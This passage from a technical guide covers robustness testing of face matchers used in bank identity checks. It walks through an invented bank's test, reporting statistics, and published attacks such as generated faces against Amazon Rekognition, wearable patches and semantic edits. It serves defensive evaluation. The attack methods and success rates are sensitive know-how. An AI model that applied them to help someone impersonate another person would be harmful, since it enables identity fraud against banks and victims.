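An API's outputs may not mean what the tester assumes. Suppose a document check can return "genuine", "fraudulent", "expired" or "unsupported". A forgery whose label changes from "fraudulent" to "unsupported" still hasn't passed. A separate rule may reject every mock licence marked "specimen", so the success rate would be zero however weak the classifier was. Some face matchers return a distance instead of a similarity score, so an attack that tries to increase the number will make the two faces match less closely. Sending a few inputs with known answers before the test will reveal most of these mistakes.

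Tarnbrook's threat model already excludes pairs that the matcher accepts before the attack. Durgule likewise analyses the course of each attack only for images that the model classified correctly before the attack, but Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on this. The tester should save the unaltered selfies in the same format as the altered ones, so that a change of format can't be mistaken for a successful attack.

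Random variation in the service's answers can also create false successes. If the matcher accepts an unaltered pair on 0.5% of calls, the first check will probably show a rejection. But over 1,000 calls, the chance of at least one acceptance is over 99%, even if the attack does nothing. Resending each successful image several times will show whether the result is stable.

Failed calls can make a system look more robust than it is if the tester counts them as rejections. Suppose the API accepts 12 of 100 altered selfies, rejects 48 and returns a rate-limit error for the other 40. The attack's success rate is 12% if the errors count as rejections and 20% if they are excluded. The true rate for all 100 selfies could be from 12% to 52%, so the tester should send requests more slowly and resubmit the 40 that failed. A query attack that treats an error as a rejection may also discard a helpful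 change to the image.

A message such as "no face found" is different because the service has processed the selfie and refused it, so an impersonation attack has failed. But a service could achieve the same result by refusing every grainy photo, including those of honest customers. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting how such refusals affect unaltered inputs. In a dodging test, the parties should decide beforehand whether a refusal counts as a successful attack.

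### A model that changes during the test

A supplier may update the model, the image processing or the decision threshold during the test. The attack success rate may then jump from one day to the next, or images that worked earlier may stop working. An update can also ruin a query attack in progress, because the attack built its perturbation from the old model's outputs.

The tester can detect this by sending the same reference images every day and comparing the scores. The set should include altered images and pairs close to the threshold, because an update might change their scores while barely changing those of ordinary images. If the scores change, the tester should separate the results from before and after the update and, if the permission allows it, repeat the test on one version.

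### A checklist for Tarnbrook

| Check | Expected result | API calls |
|---|---|---|
| Send 40 pairs with known answers and compare the crops | Correct answers, and crops that match those in the attack code | 40 |
| Attack an ordinary face model with the same code | Success on nearly every pair | 0 |
| Double the steps and add restarts on the surrogates | Little change in the success rate | 0 |
| Send three noisy selfies for each of the 500 pairs | Far fewer successes than the attack | 1,500 |
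| Send 40 reference pairs on each of ten working days | The same scores every day | 400 |
| Resend every successful image once for each attacker | The same answer as before | Up to 1,000 |
| Compare the results with the supplier's PGD, pair by pair | PGD succeeds on nearly every pair that the API attack does | 0 |

These checks need up to 2,940 calls, about 0.6% of the number Tarnbrook has approved for the attacks. The existing permission doesn't cover them, so the bank and the supplier should add them to it before the test. Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient", and the same is true of these checks.

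### From 3% to 34%

In this invented example, the tester starts by trying the applicant's three transfer images per pair on 100 pilot pairs. The matcher accepts at least one image for 3 pairs. It does the same for 2 pairs when given three noisy selfies per pair, so the attack works barely better than noise.

The tester's code works on an ordinary face model that was not used to make the images, where 46 of the 100 pairs succeed. The average similarity score rises from 0.15 to 0.62 on the surrogates, but only to 0.19 on the API. The crops from the staging copy show that this is because the supplier's detector includes more hair and background. The face is therefore about 15% smaller than in the tester's crops, and the perturbation no longer lines up with the network's input as intended.

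The tester recomputes the images using the supplier's crop and resizing method, with the same surrogates and the same ε. The matcher now accepts 34 of the 100 pairs, while the noise result stays at 2. When the tester instead averages the attack over five common detectors, using no information from the supplier, it succeeds on 27 pairs. The 27 is the better estimate of what an applicant with no inside knowledge could achieve, and the 34 is the estimate for one who has learned how the service crops faces.

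Because the tester used the pilot pairs to improve the attack, the chosen settings may happen to suit those pairs. The final success rates should therefore come from running both versions, unchanged, on pairs that were not used in debugging.

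## Calculating and reporting robust accuracy

Once Tarnbrook's tester has fixed the cropping and run the attacks on new pairs, the raw result is a list of which attacks succeeded on each pair. Some ways of turning that list into a percentage make a vulnerable system look safe.

### Combining attacks image by image

Suppose a document check classifies 970 of 1,000 unaltered images correctly. Attack A makes it misclassify 60 of the 970, and attack B makes it misclassify 50. Both attacks succeed on 20 of these images, so at least one attack succeeds on 60 + 50 − 20 = 90.

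| Attack | Images still classified correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 970 | 97.0% |
| A alone | 910 | 91.0% |
| B alone | 920 | 92.0% |
| A or B, whichever works on the image | 880 | 88.0% |

For each of the 90 images, the tester has found an allowed perturbation that makes the classifier misclassify it, so none of them can count towards robust accuracy, which is at most 88.0%. A third attack might lower this figure by causing errors on some of the remaining 880 images, but no further testing can raise it.

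To write this as a formula, let c(i, a) be 1 if the classifier is right about image i under attack a, and 0 if it is wrong, with "no attack" as one of the options for a. Then

robust accuracy ≤ (1/N) · Σᵢ minₐ c(i, a) ≤ minₐ (1/N) · Σᵢ c(i, a)

The middle expression takes the worst result for each image and then averages these results, which gives 88.0%. The right-hand expression averages the results for each attack separately and then takes the lowest average, which gives 91.0%.

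Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, called the image-by-image method attack bundling and showed how much the other method can understate the error rate. With 1,000 images and 1,000 attacks that each break a different one, each attack alone gives an error rate of 0.1%, but an attacker who can choose an attack for each image raises it to 100%. Real attacks overlap much more in the images they break. Still, Croce and Hein say they put four attacks into AutoAttack partly because attacks with similar overall results may succeed on different images.

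If a report gives only the total for each attack, readers can't tell how much the attacks overlap. In the document-check example, totals of 60 and 50 are compatible with a combined accuracy from 86% to 91%. Publishing anonymous results for each image solves this and lets others add new attacks later.

A table of many weak attacks can also mislead. In a made-up example, Goodfellow lists error rates of 3%, 11% and 99% for three attacks on one model. The model does well against the first two, but an attacker would use the third.

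Goodfellow's method assumes the attacker can try several attacks on an image and see which one works. Tarnbrook's applicant can make only three calls, so his success rate should combine only the three images he submits. Robust accuracy doesn't depend on who the attacker is, so it should combine every attack anyone ran at the same ε, including the supplier's PGD. The report should give a success rate for each attacker and one upper bound on robust accuracy.

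Random testing cannot replace these attacks. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion trials, but an attacker who searches for the fault might find it quickly.

A report should also state the denominator of the attack success rate. The two attacks caused the classifier to misclassify 90 of the 970 images it had initially classified correctly, which is a rate of 9.3%, or 9.0% of all 1,000 images. The total error under attack is 12.0%, because it includes the 30 images the classifier got wrong before any attack. One supplier's 9.0% attack success rate is therefore not comparable with another's 12.0% total error.

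### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Suppose a face-match test contains 900 genuine pairs (two photos of one person) and 100 impostor pairs. The matcher accepts all the genuine pairs, and the attack makes it accept all the impostor pairs too. It is right on 900 of the 1,000 pairs, so its accuracy under attack is 90%. A program that accepted every pair would get the same score.

The 90% comes entirely from the mix of pairs. With 500 pairs of each kind, the same matcher would score 50%. The report should therefore give a separate rate for each kind of error, all at the decision threshold that the live system uses:

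- the impersonation rate, which is the share of attacked impostor pairs that the matcher accepts
- the dodging rate, which is the share of attacked genuine pairs that it rejects
- the FMR and FNMR on unaltered photos

Clean error rates can't stand in for attack rates. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the test rules of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login and identity-checking products, warns that the false acceptance rate describes impostors who simply show their own face. It therefore gives no information about a dedicated attack.

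A report should list the clean rates beside the attack rates because the same threshold affects all four. The table repeats the thresholds from the start of this reference and adds invented attack rates.

| Threshold | FMR | FNMR | Impersonation | Dodging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 55% | 21% |
| 0.40 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 26% | 42% |
| 0.50 | 1 in 100,000 | 3.0% | 9% | 67% |

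A supplier who quotes the 9% impersonation rate from the bottom row with the 0.9% FNMR from the middle row is combining results from two different thresholds, and the matcher doesn't achieve both rates at either one. FIDO's rules prevent this by requiring the same fixed threshold for both error rates throughout the test.

The tester can't always calculate the other rows from one set of attacks. A query attack that stops once the score passes 0.40 may leave the image at 0.41. That image would fail at a threshold of 0.50, but an attacker facing that threshold would have kept going. The tester therefore has to rerun the attack for each threshold.

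### How much the sample can support

In the pilot, the misaligned attack succeeded on 3 of 100 pairs. Another 100 pairs might have given 1 or 6, so the report needs a confidence interval as well as the rate. The exact binomial interval is the standard choice for a simple count. Its upper limit is the true rate at which 3 or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which 3 or more would. The 95% interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5% for 3 successes in 100 trials, and from about 19% to 37% for the pilot's later result of 27 in 100.

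The textbook 95% confidence interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when successful attacks are rare. If no attacks succeed, the interval has zero width, even though the test hasn't proved that the attack never works.

If an attack has no successes in N independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is roughly 3/N. If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN), which falls to 5% when pN is about 3. An attack that fails on all 300 pairs is still compatible with a true success rate of about 1%.

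| Independent trials without a success | Upper limit on the true rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

To support a rate of one in a million, the tester would need about three million independent trials with no successes. If no person could appear in more than one pair, that would take six million volunteers.

FIDO accepts 80% confidence, which lowers the limit to 1.61/N. In its simulation of 298,900 comparisons, a product could make 23 false matches and still meet a maximum rate of 1 in 10,000 at 80% confidence, but only 17 at 95%. Readers comparing two reports should check which confidence level each one uses.

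Robust accuracy estimates are also subject to sampling error. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* evaluated each model with AutoAttack on 1,024 images. If a model classifies about half of those images correctly under attack, the margin of error is about ±3 percentage points.

All these intervals account only for sampling error. They don't account for attacks that nobody tried, so robust accuracy could be 40% even if the interval around 88% is very narrow.

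### Pairs that share a person

Tarnbrook's pairs come from only 120 volunteers, so the trials aren't independent. If one volunteer's face is easy to imitate, the attack will probably succeed on most of the pairs in which he is the victim. The bank learns less from those successes than from the same number spread over many people.

Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, studied this problem for ordinary false matches. When a test compares every pair among G people, the variance of the measured rate is

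[2V + 4(G − 2)C] / [G(G − 1)]

where V is the variance of one pair's result and C is the covariance between two pairs that share a person. With 120 people there are 7,140 pairs. If the results of pairs that share a person have a correlation (C/V) of only 0.01, the 7,140 pairs carry as much information as about 2,100 independent ones.

In a simulation by Fogliato and colleagues, confidence intervals that did not account for the same people appearing in several comparisons could make one of two equally accurate matchers look worse than the other. The researchers strongly advise against such intervals. They recommend the Wilson interval with its variance adjusted for the dependence between comparisons. Like the exact interval, it works for error rates near zero.

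Another common remedy is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples of people from the original group and measures how much the rate varies between them. It works less well for rare errors because many of the new samples contain none. Two popular versions also gave intervals that were too narrow for false matches. FIDO's procedure, which resamples people, then reference photos, then attempts, looks similar to one of these versions, so its limits may also be somewhat optimistic.

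When a FIDO test produces no false matches, the rules let testers skip the bootstrap and treat every pair of people as independent. One hundred people give 4,950 pairs, which is just enough to support a false match rate of 1 in 3,000 at 80% confidence. Fogliato and colleagues found that dependence between pairs matters least when errors are very rare, which limits the harm from this shortcut. Successful attacks are much more common than ordinary false matches, so there is more reason to account for dependence in a robustness test.

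Tarnbrook tested 100 pairs in the pilot and has 400 left for the final test. Each volunteer appears in an average of six to seven of these 400 pairs, so each pair shares a person with about 11 others. If the correlation between such pairs is 0.09, the variance of the measured success rate is about twice what it would be for independent pairs (1 + 11 × 0.09 ≈ 2). The 400 pairs then give about as much precision as 200 independent pairs. For a success rate of 26%, the confidence interval widens from 22–31% to 20–33%.

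Fogliato and colleagues found that even the adjusted intervals were sometimes too narrow on a large set of police mugshots. They suggest that photos taken on the same day, with the same camera and lighting, may be related even when they show different people. Tarnbrook could reduce this problem by photographing its volunteers on several days and with several phones.

### Results for demographic groups

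Some groups of customers can be much easier to impersonate than the average success rate suggests. As the DHS rally showed, false matches are far more common between demographically similar people. The tester should therefore form impostor pairs within groups and report the clean FMR for each group too.

FIDO offers an optional check of this kind for age, gender and skin tone. It requires at least 245 people and a false rejection rate below 6% in every group. FIDO used simulations to choose the 6% limit, so that a product would rarely fail because of chance differences between small groups. The check doesn't cover false acceptances or attacks, so passing it doesn't show who is easiest to impersonate.

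Suppose Tarnbrook's volunteers fall into three skin-tone groups of 40, and the applicant's attack succeeds on 31 of 134 pairs (23%) in one group, 33 of 133 (25%) in another and 40 of 133 (30%) in the last. After allowing for volunteers who appear in more than one pair, the gap between two groups would have to be about 15 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The bank has found no clear difference, but it hasn't shown that the groups are equally safe. To detect a gap of 7 points, it would need between four and five times as many volunteers.

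### Repeated attempts

A success rate per attempt understates the risk if the attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attack has a 2% chance of success per attempt and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%. FIDO's rules for remote identity checks allow a user up to five transactions, each of which may include several attempts before the system gives its final answer, so the report should define an attempt.

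Independence is only an assumption here. If the attack only works on the same 2% of pairs every time, five attempts still succeed on only 2%. If each attempt succeeds on a different 2%, the total is 10%. Making all the permitted attempts on each pair is safer because it measures the combined rate directly.

Suppose that in Tarnbrook's final test, the applicant's three selfies succeed on 56, 44 and 36 of the 400 pairs, or 14%, 11% and 9%. The formula for independent attempts gives a combined success rate of 30%. But some pairs are easy for more than one attack, so at least one selfie succeeds on only 104 pairs, or 26%, which is the rate the bank should report.

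### A precedent from presentation attacks

Testing systems against masks and printed photos raised a similar reporting problem. The international standard *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (ISO/IEC 30107-3, 2023) addresses it by requiring a separate error rate for each type of fake. A type is a method of production, such as printing faces on one model of printer. The main measure for a complete system is the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of attacks of one type that the system accepts. For a given level of attacker skill and resources, the standard uses the highest IAPAR of any type.

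An example in the standard shows why the average is a poor guide. Two systems face ten types of fake:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected overall | 90% | 85% |
| Success of the worst type | 100% | 15% |

System 1 has the better average because it stops nine attack types completely, but it never detects the tenth. Anyone who discovers that type can get in every time, so System 2 is more secure. System 1 is more secure only if something else stops attackers from using the tenth type.

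FIDO's certification for remote face checks uses both kinds of limit. Each of 14 attack types may succeed in at most 7% of attempts, and the success rate across all types must stay below 4%. With 150 attempts per type, a product can accept 10 attempts of one type, or 6.7%, and still pass. The exact confidence interval for that rate runs from about 3% to 12%, so a product that only just passes might have a true rate well above 7%. The 150 attempts also involve only 15 people, which makes the result even less certain.

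Several of these practices suit a pixel test. ISO/IEC have separate measures for impostors and concealers, people who want the system not to recognise them, which matches the split between impersonation and dodging. They also define a measure that adds the impostors' success rate to the false rejection rate at the same threshold. A system couldn't get a good total by rejecting everybody, because it would score 0% on the first rate but 100% on the second. However, the sum weights fraud and inconvenience equally, so it shouldn't replace the separate rates.

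ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks made at the camera or other capture device, such as wearing a mask, so a test that sends altered files to an API falls outside its scope. A supplier may say that its report on such a test follows the standard's principles, but not that it conforms to the standard.

Nobody can list every material and method for making a fake, and ISO/IEC warn that the error rate for one set of fakes can't be assumed to apply to another. In a pixel test, by contrast, a budget of ε = 8/255 defines exactly which images an attacker may use, so robust accuracy has a true value even though the tester can't calculate it. Combining attacks image by image brings the estimate closer to that value. The IAPAR of the worst type of fake, like the 91.0% in the document-check example, is based on one attack for everybody, so a pixel test should go further than the standard does.

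Finally, mask tests are hard to repeat because a small change in position or in the system's hardware can alter the result. Recorded results from image files are easier to check, since a second tester can resend the same files and should get the same answers if the model hasn't changed. However, a more skilled tester might still find more effective images, just as ISO/IEC expect different testers to get different results with the same type of mask. The report should therefore state how much time and expertise went into the attacks.

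### From success rates to losses

A bank that knows an attack succeeds on 26% of pairs still doesn't know how much money it will lose. A rough estimate of the yearly loss is

attackers per year × success rate × share that also pass the other checks × average loss

Suppose half of the successful adversarial selfies also pass the other checks, and each fraudulent account costs £2,000. At a 26% attack success rate, ten attackers a year would cost about £2,600, and 1,000 would cost £260,000. The robustness test measures only the success rate. It doesn't show how many real applicants would try the attack, because the tester adds one to every impostor pair.

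The bank can estimate the number of attackers from its fraud records, but these leave out attacks that nobody noticed. That number may also grow once criminals learn that an attack works, or once someone sells a tool that automates it. The bank can calculate the loss for several plausible numbers of attackers and find how many it would take for a stronger matcher to pay for itself.

Multiplying the success rate by the total number of applications would seriously overestimate fraud. With 200,000 applications a year, it would predict 52,000 fraudulent accounts, which would be accurate only if every applicant were a fraudster who could control the pixel values of the selfie.

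### A model report

Tarnbrook's original threat model leaves out dodging. Suppose the bank has since decided to search for duplicate customers, and the supplier has agreed to add a dodging test with one pair of photos from each volunteer. The results below are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | The supplier's face matcher, version 4.2, on a staging copy with the live image processing |
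| Dates | 7 to 18 September 2026; the reference images gave the same scores every day |
| Decision threshold | 0.40, the same as in the live service |
| Attackers and access | An applicant who sees pass or fail; someone with API credentials who sees the similarity score; the supplier, with full access to the model |
| Pixel control | Assumed: the attacker controls every pixel value of the selfie that reaches the API |
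| Perturbation budget | L-infinity norm, ε = 8/255, measured in the saved PNG file; up to 9/255 in the crop that reaches the model, because resizing sharpens the image |
| Query budget | 3 calls per pair for the applicant; 1,000 for the attacker with API credentials |
| Attacks | Applicant: three transfer images from five surrogates. API credentials: transfer images, then the Square Attack. Supplier: PGD with 100 steps and 10 restarts |
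| Effort | One tester with experience of published attack code, ten working days; up to one hour of computing per pair |
| Sample | 120 volunteers; 400 impostor pairs, each from within one skin-tone group; 120 genuine pairs |
| Denominators | Pairs that the matcher judged correctly before the attack: all 400 impostor pairs and 119 genuine pairs |
| Exclusions | 100 pilot pairs used to improve the attacks; one genuine pair that the matcher rejected before the attack |
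| Failed calls | 23 rate-limit errors, all resent; 11 "no face found" answers to impersonation attempts, counted as failed attempts |
| Intervals | 95%. Adjusted Wilson for impostor pairs, which share volunteers; exact binomial for the rest |
| Not tested | Dodging with API credentials; random noise with 1,000 calls; other values of ε |

| Result at a threshold of 0.40 | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
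|---|---|---|---|
| FMR, unaltered photos (supplier's data) | 10 of 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 to 1.8 in 10,000 |
| FNMR, unaltered photos (supplier's data) | 9 of 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.4% to 1.7% |
| Impersonation: three selfies with random noise | 8 of 400 | 2.0% | 0.8% to 5.0% |
| Impersonation: applicant without inside knowledge | 104 of 400 | 26.0% | 20.4% to 32.5% |
| Impersonation: applicant who knows how the service crops faces | 132 of 400 | 33.0% | 26.9% to 39.8% |
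| Impersonation: attacker with API credentials | 204 of 400 | 51.0% | 44.1% to 57.8% |
| Impersonation: supplier's PGD | 384 of 400 | 96.0% | 92.3% to 98.0% |
| Dodging: applicant | 50 of 119 | 42% | 33% to 51% |
| Impostor pairs that withstood every attack | 10 of 400 | 2.5% | 1.1% to 5.7% |

The last row is the upper bound on robust accuracy for impostor pairs. It is 2.5%, lower than the 4.0% that PGD alone would give, because the API attacks succeeded on six pairs that the supplier's PGD missed. The gap between 2.5% and the applicant's results shows how much of the matcher's protection depends on attackers having little access to it.

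Both clean error rates just meet the NIST limits, but their intervals extend beyond the limits, so the supplier's data don't establish that the matcher complies.

FIDO also asks laboratories to log every interaction with the system, including the time, the tester, the type of attempt, and the expected and actual outcomes. The laboratory keeps the log in case questions arise and leaves participants' identities out of the report. Tarnbrook can do the same, keeping its log until the agreed deletion date.

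Unlike the two tables, a sales brochure might give only one figure: "Independent tests show that our face matcher is 97% robust to adversarial attacks." The supplier could get that figure from the first pilot, in which the misaligned images failed on 97 of 100 pairs. It could also get it from the final results, even though the applicant passed as somebody else on 104 of the 400 impostor pairs attacked. The supplier would only have to add 3,600 unaltered genuine pairs. With an FNMR of 0.9%, the matcher would be correct on 3,568 of the genuine pairs and 296 of the impostor pairs, which is 96.6% of the total.

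## Attacks outside the pixel budget and the standards that test for them

Tarnbrook's test covers an attacker who starts from his own selfie and changes each colour value by at most 8 levels (8/255). Attackers can instead submit a computer-generated face, wear something that causes the matcher to misidentify them, or replace the camera's output with a video of the victim. A matcher could resist every perturbation within the 8-level limit and still fail against all three attacks.

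### Generated faces against Amazon Rekognition

*Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) measured one such attack on the face-comparison API of Amazon's cloud image-analysis service, Rekognition. The API returns a confidence score between 0 and 100. The default decision threshold is 80, and Amazon recommends a threshold of at least 99 for law enforcement.

The simulated attacker had no photo of the victim and no inside knowledge of the model. The attacker could send 100 face images and see how each scored against the victim's enrolled photo. The attack then produced a new face, with no limit on how far it could differ from any existing picture. The table shows how often, for people in three public datasets, the service accepted that face as the victim.

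| Dataset | Threshold 80 | Threshold 90 | Threshold 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 99.9% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| CFP-FP | 99.9% | 99.8% | 95.2% |
| AgeDB | 100% | 100% | 96.9% |

When the researchers repeated an earlier 100-query attack on the same version of the service, it succeeded on about 21% of the LFW faces at a threshold of 80 but on fewer than 1% at 99. Before this work, a strict threshold had looked like a good defence.

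A year earlier, an overlapping team had attacked the same API in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025). They also used 100 face images and succeeded more than 93% of the time at the default threshold, but at most 13.7% of their faces scored above 99. That 13.7% isn't directly comparable with the later 92.8%, because the earlier attack had the harder task of generating faces that kept characteristics the attacker had chosen, such as a different gender from the victim's.

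The 2026 attack also worked on three open-source face models, with success rates from 32.6% to 89.3% on LFW. The models' thresholds gave an estimated false match rate of 1 in a million, a hundred times stricter than NIST's limit. The attack succeeded least often against the model that differed from the attacker's surrogate in architecture, training data and loss function, which fits the pattern for transfer attacks. Amazon's formula for its confidence score isn't public, so a threshold of 99 doesn't translate directly into a false match rate.

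A face-comparison API is only one part of account opening. Kim and colleagues sent image files directly to the API and did not test presentation attack detection or attack a live deployment. They acknowledge that printing a face or showing it to a camera could distort it. Tarnbrook's applicant gets three attempts and sees only a pass or a fail each time, so he couldn't collect 100 scores in the app.

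A thief with a stolen licence also has less use for the attack, because its main achievement is to impersonate somebody whose face the attacker has never seen, and the thief already has the victim's portrait. The result matters more for a login check against a stored face, or for an insider who can read the supplier's raw scores. The researchers said the generated faces didn't look like the victims, although some scored higher than a second genuine photo. An employee who compared such a face with the licence would have good reason to reject it.

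Two measures discussed for query attacks, hiding the scores and limiting comparisons against one reference photo, should also help here, although an insider might still see the scores. At a threshold of 99, the attack's success rate stayed low until about 50 queries, then rose sharply. At thresholds of 80 and 90, it approached 100% by about 60 queries, so a bank with a lower threshold would need a tighter limit.

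Changing the matcher is another option. The researchers tried their attack on two models trained with different defences, at an estimated false match rate of 1 in a million. The first defence spreads face templates more evenly, and the attack succeeded 41.3% of the time, compared with 85% to 89% for similar models without it. The second makes the model arrange faces differently from open-source models, and the attack succeeded 0.13% of the time. The attacker used the same surrogate throughout, so the study doesn't show how well the second defence would work against someone who chose a surrogate to suit it.

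The 2025 study included one test on a complete service, a popular dating app. Kim and colleagues registered fake profile pictures made from their own selfies. The accounts passed the app's real-time face check and received verification badges, although the person in front of the camera differed from the profile picture in obvious ways, such as gender.

In that test the camera saw a real, live person and the false image was the reference photo, so presentation attack detection on the live video had nothing to find. The equivalent in account opening would be a forged licence whose portrait matches the fraudster's face while appearing to show somebody else. Tarnbrook's threat model allows changes only to the selfie, so its results don't cover this case. The bank would have to rely on the document check to catch the forgery.

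Tarnbrook could add generated faces to its programme as a separate test. It would need 100 scored queries for each of 120 volunteers and one call to check each finished face, or 12,120 calls in total, about 2.4% of the number already approved for the pixel attacks. The bank and the supplier would have to approve the test separately, and the volunteers would have to consent to it, because the generated faces derive from their biometric data. The report should list the result separately from robust accuracy at 8/255.

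### Patches and edited faces

An attacker who can't inject a file needs a change that still works when captured by a camera. Kaznacheev and colleagues designed a grey pattern to wear on the forehead, which alters a small part of the face by a large amount. They designed it for dodging, and a single pattern had to work for everybody.

On digital images from LFW, the patch stopped ArcFace from matching 80.7% of pairs. It also stopped FaceNet, which the researchers had not used to design it, from matching 86.4%. Some of this effect comes from covering the forehead. A plain rectangle in the same place stopped FaceNet from matching 15.9% of pairs, and a patch of skin copied from another person's forehead did so for 68.2%. Against ArcFace, those two controls succeeded on only 2.3% and 5.7% of pairs, so the pattern itself mattered there.

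Ten people then wore the printed patch in one-minute videos, indoors and outdoors. The researchers searched for each face in a database that included ten reference photos of the wearer. ArcFace misidentified the wearer in 63% to 72% of frames, and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. The published physical results include no plain-patch control, so they don't show how much of the effect came from the pattern. The trial also didn't test any commercial system.

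Like other dodging attacks, the patch would mainly help an applicant evade a search for duplicate customers. The applicant would also have to pass the face match while wearing it. The search probably uses the same templates as the face match, so one patch is unlikely to defeat the search and still pass the match unless the two steps use different reference photos or thresholds. Any employee who saw the selfie would also notice the pattern.

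Semantic edits change features such as a face's apparent age, expression, pose or lighting while trying to keep the person recognisable. Making somebody look slightly older can alter thousands of pixel values by far more than 8 levels. In *STYLEAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) built an attack, BoundStyle, that makes these edits with an image generator. They limit the size of the edit in the generator's internal representation instead of the change to each pixel.

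With full (white-box) access to the model, BoundStyle's largest edits reduced the average accuracy of seven face models from over 99% to about 46% on LFW. All the attacks were dodging attacks on genuine pairs. Edits computed on one model also transferred well to others, with accuracy typically within 5 to 15 percentage points of the white-box figure.

Training against pixel perturbations gave almost no protection from these edits and changed accuracy under BoundStyle by only about one point. A supplier could therefore improve its score in an L-infinity test without making its matcher any better at handling edited faces. Filters such as blurring and JPEG compression raised accuracy by at most 6 points.

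The same paper introduces StyleAT, which trains a face model on semantic edits, pixel perturbations and unaltered photos together. The table shows the share of genuine pairs that two networks still match under attack, before and after this training. The attacker has full access to both the model and the defence.

| Dataset and size of edit | ResNet, ordinary | ResNet, StyleAT | RepVGG, ordinary | RepVGG, StyleAT |
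|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW, second largest | 70.8% | 84.3% | 69.4% | 84.7% |
| LFW, largest | 39.5% | 50.7% | 40.5% | 54.3% |
| VGG-Face, second largest | 59.6% | 65.4% | 60.3% | 69.9% |
| VGG-Face, largest | 34.6% | 35.3% | 32.0% | 35.7% |

StyleAT helped substantially on LFW, but the model still failed to match nearly half the pairs with the largest edits. On VGG-Face, the gains at that edit size were too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of only 156 pairs, compared with 216 for LFW. People also found the subjects much harder to recognise in the most heavily edited images, so the second-largest edits are a fairer test of the matcher.

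The training did not noticeably reduce accuracy on unaltered photos, unlike the adversarial training discussed earlier. But Shapira and colleagues set their threshold at a false match rate of 1 in 100, a hundred times looser than NIST's limit, and a small loss might appear at a stricter threshold. The study did not test impersonation, so it doesn't show whether StyleAT would make a thief's edited selfie less likely to match a stolen licence.

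### Methods seen in real fraud

Published accounts of KYC fraud mainly describe forged documents, synthetic faces and false camera feeds. FinCEN (2024), the financial crime unit of the US Treasury, reported that banks had filed more suspicious activity reports about suspected deepfakes since 2023. Criminals had altered or generated images for driving licences and passports, sometimes combining them with stolen personal details. Some had opened accounts this way and used them to launder the proceeds of other frauds. FinCEN also warned about webcam plugins that can replace live video with a recording.

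The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) examined tools that its researchers had found on criminal forums, Telegram and social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Of 17 face-swapping tools, five could swap faces in real time, and three of those could also feed the result into a verification session. Another eight tools replaced a device's camera feed. Three of these were free, and the others cost about $10 to $3,000.

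The study's conclusions about how well these tools work are more tentative. Its summary says that some can already undermine digital KYC, but the findings on face swaps are based on the tools' documentation and websites, with no direct testing. It concludes that most of the camera tools would struggle against services with unpredictable prompts and integrity checks in the app. The World Economic Forum also cites figures from two suppliers, which can count attacks that nobody else can but also sell the defences. One of them, iProov, reported a 783% rise in injection attacks in 2024.

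MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, collects attacks on AI systems in a public database called ATLAS. Its cases range from real crimes to authorised exercises, so the number of cases is a poor measure of fraud:

| Case | What happened | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Camera hijack in China | Two people used a virtual camera to pass a tax system's face check, then issued false invoices | Real fraud, $77 million |
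| ProKYC | Researchers found a tool for sale that creates fake documents and deepfake selfie videos | A criminal product |
| Mobile KYC | iProov's testers used face swaps and a virtual camera to complete an identity check | Exercise in a test environment |
| Commercial face identification | MITRE's own testers used a physical attack to cause a chosen misidentification | Exercise |

The details of the first case come from two entries titled *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*. PromptRiskDB's entry republishes the one in ATLAS, while the 2023 entry in AVID, another database of AI failures, dates the scheme from 2018. AVID files the case under "Adversarial Example", although the attackers presented a generated video. Anyone counting cases by that label would wrongly treat this one as evidence that criminals use small pixel perturbations.

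PromptRiskDB's *ProKYC* says that criminals can buy the tool to get past checks at cryptocurrency exchanges and similar services. SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) says that the mobile KYC case came from a supplier's exercise. The case in PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* is the closest to an adversarial example in the research sense, and the attackers were MITRE's own staff.

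### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argued in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" that research on adversarial examples had drifted from practice. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the group, which included people from industry and universities, could not identify a real attacker who had computed gradients to create an adversarial attack.

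*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that simple changes that need no knowledge of the model are more practical than gradient-based attacks against software that detects network intrusions. Attackers can't see the deployed model's gradients, outsiders aren't supposed to query it, and the measurements it uses constrain one another.

That argument applies only partly to face matching. Attackers rarely have a supplier's gradients, but they can download face models and compute gradients on those. Some suppliers sell API access, so outsiders can send queries. Attackers can also change each pixel almost independently, whereas changing one property of network traffic often forces changes to others. Gradient attacks are therefore technically easier against face matchers than against intrusion detectors.

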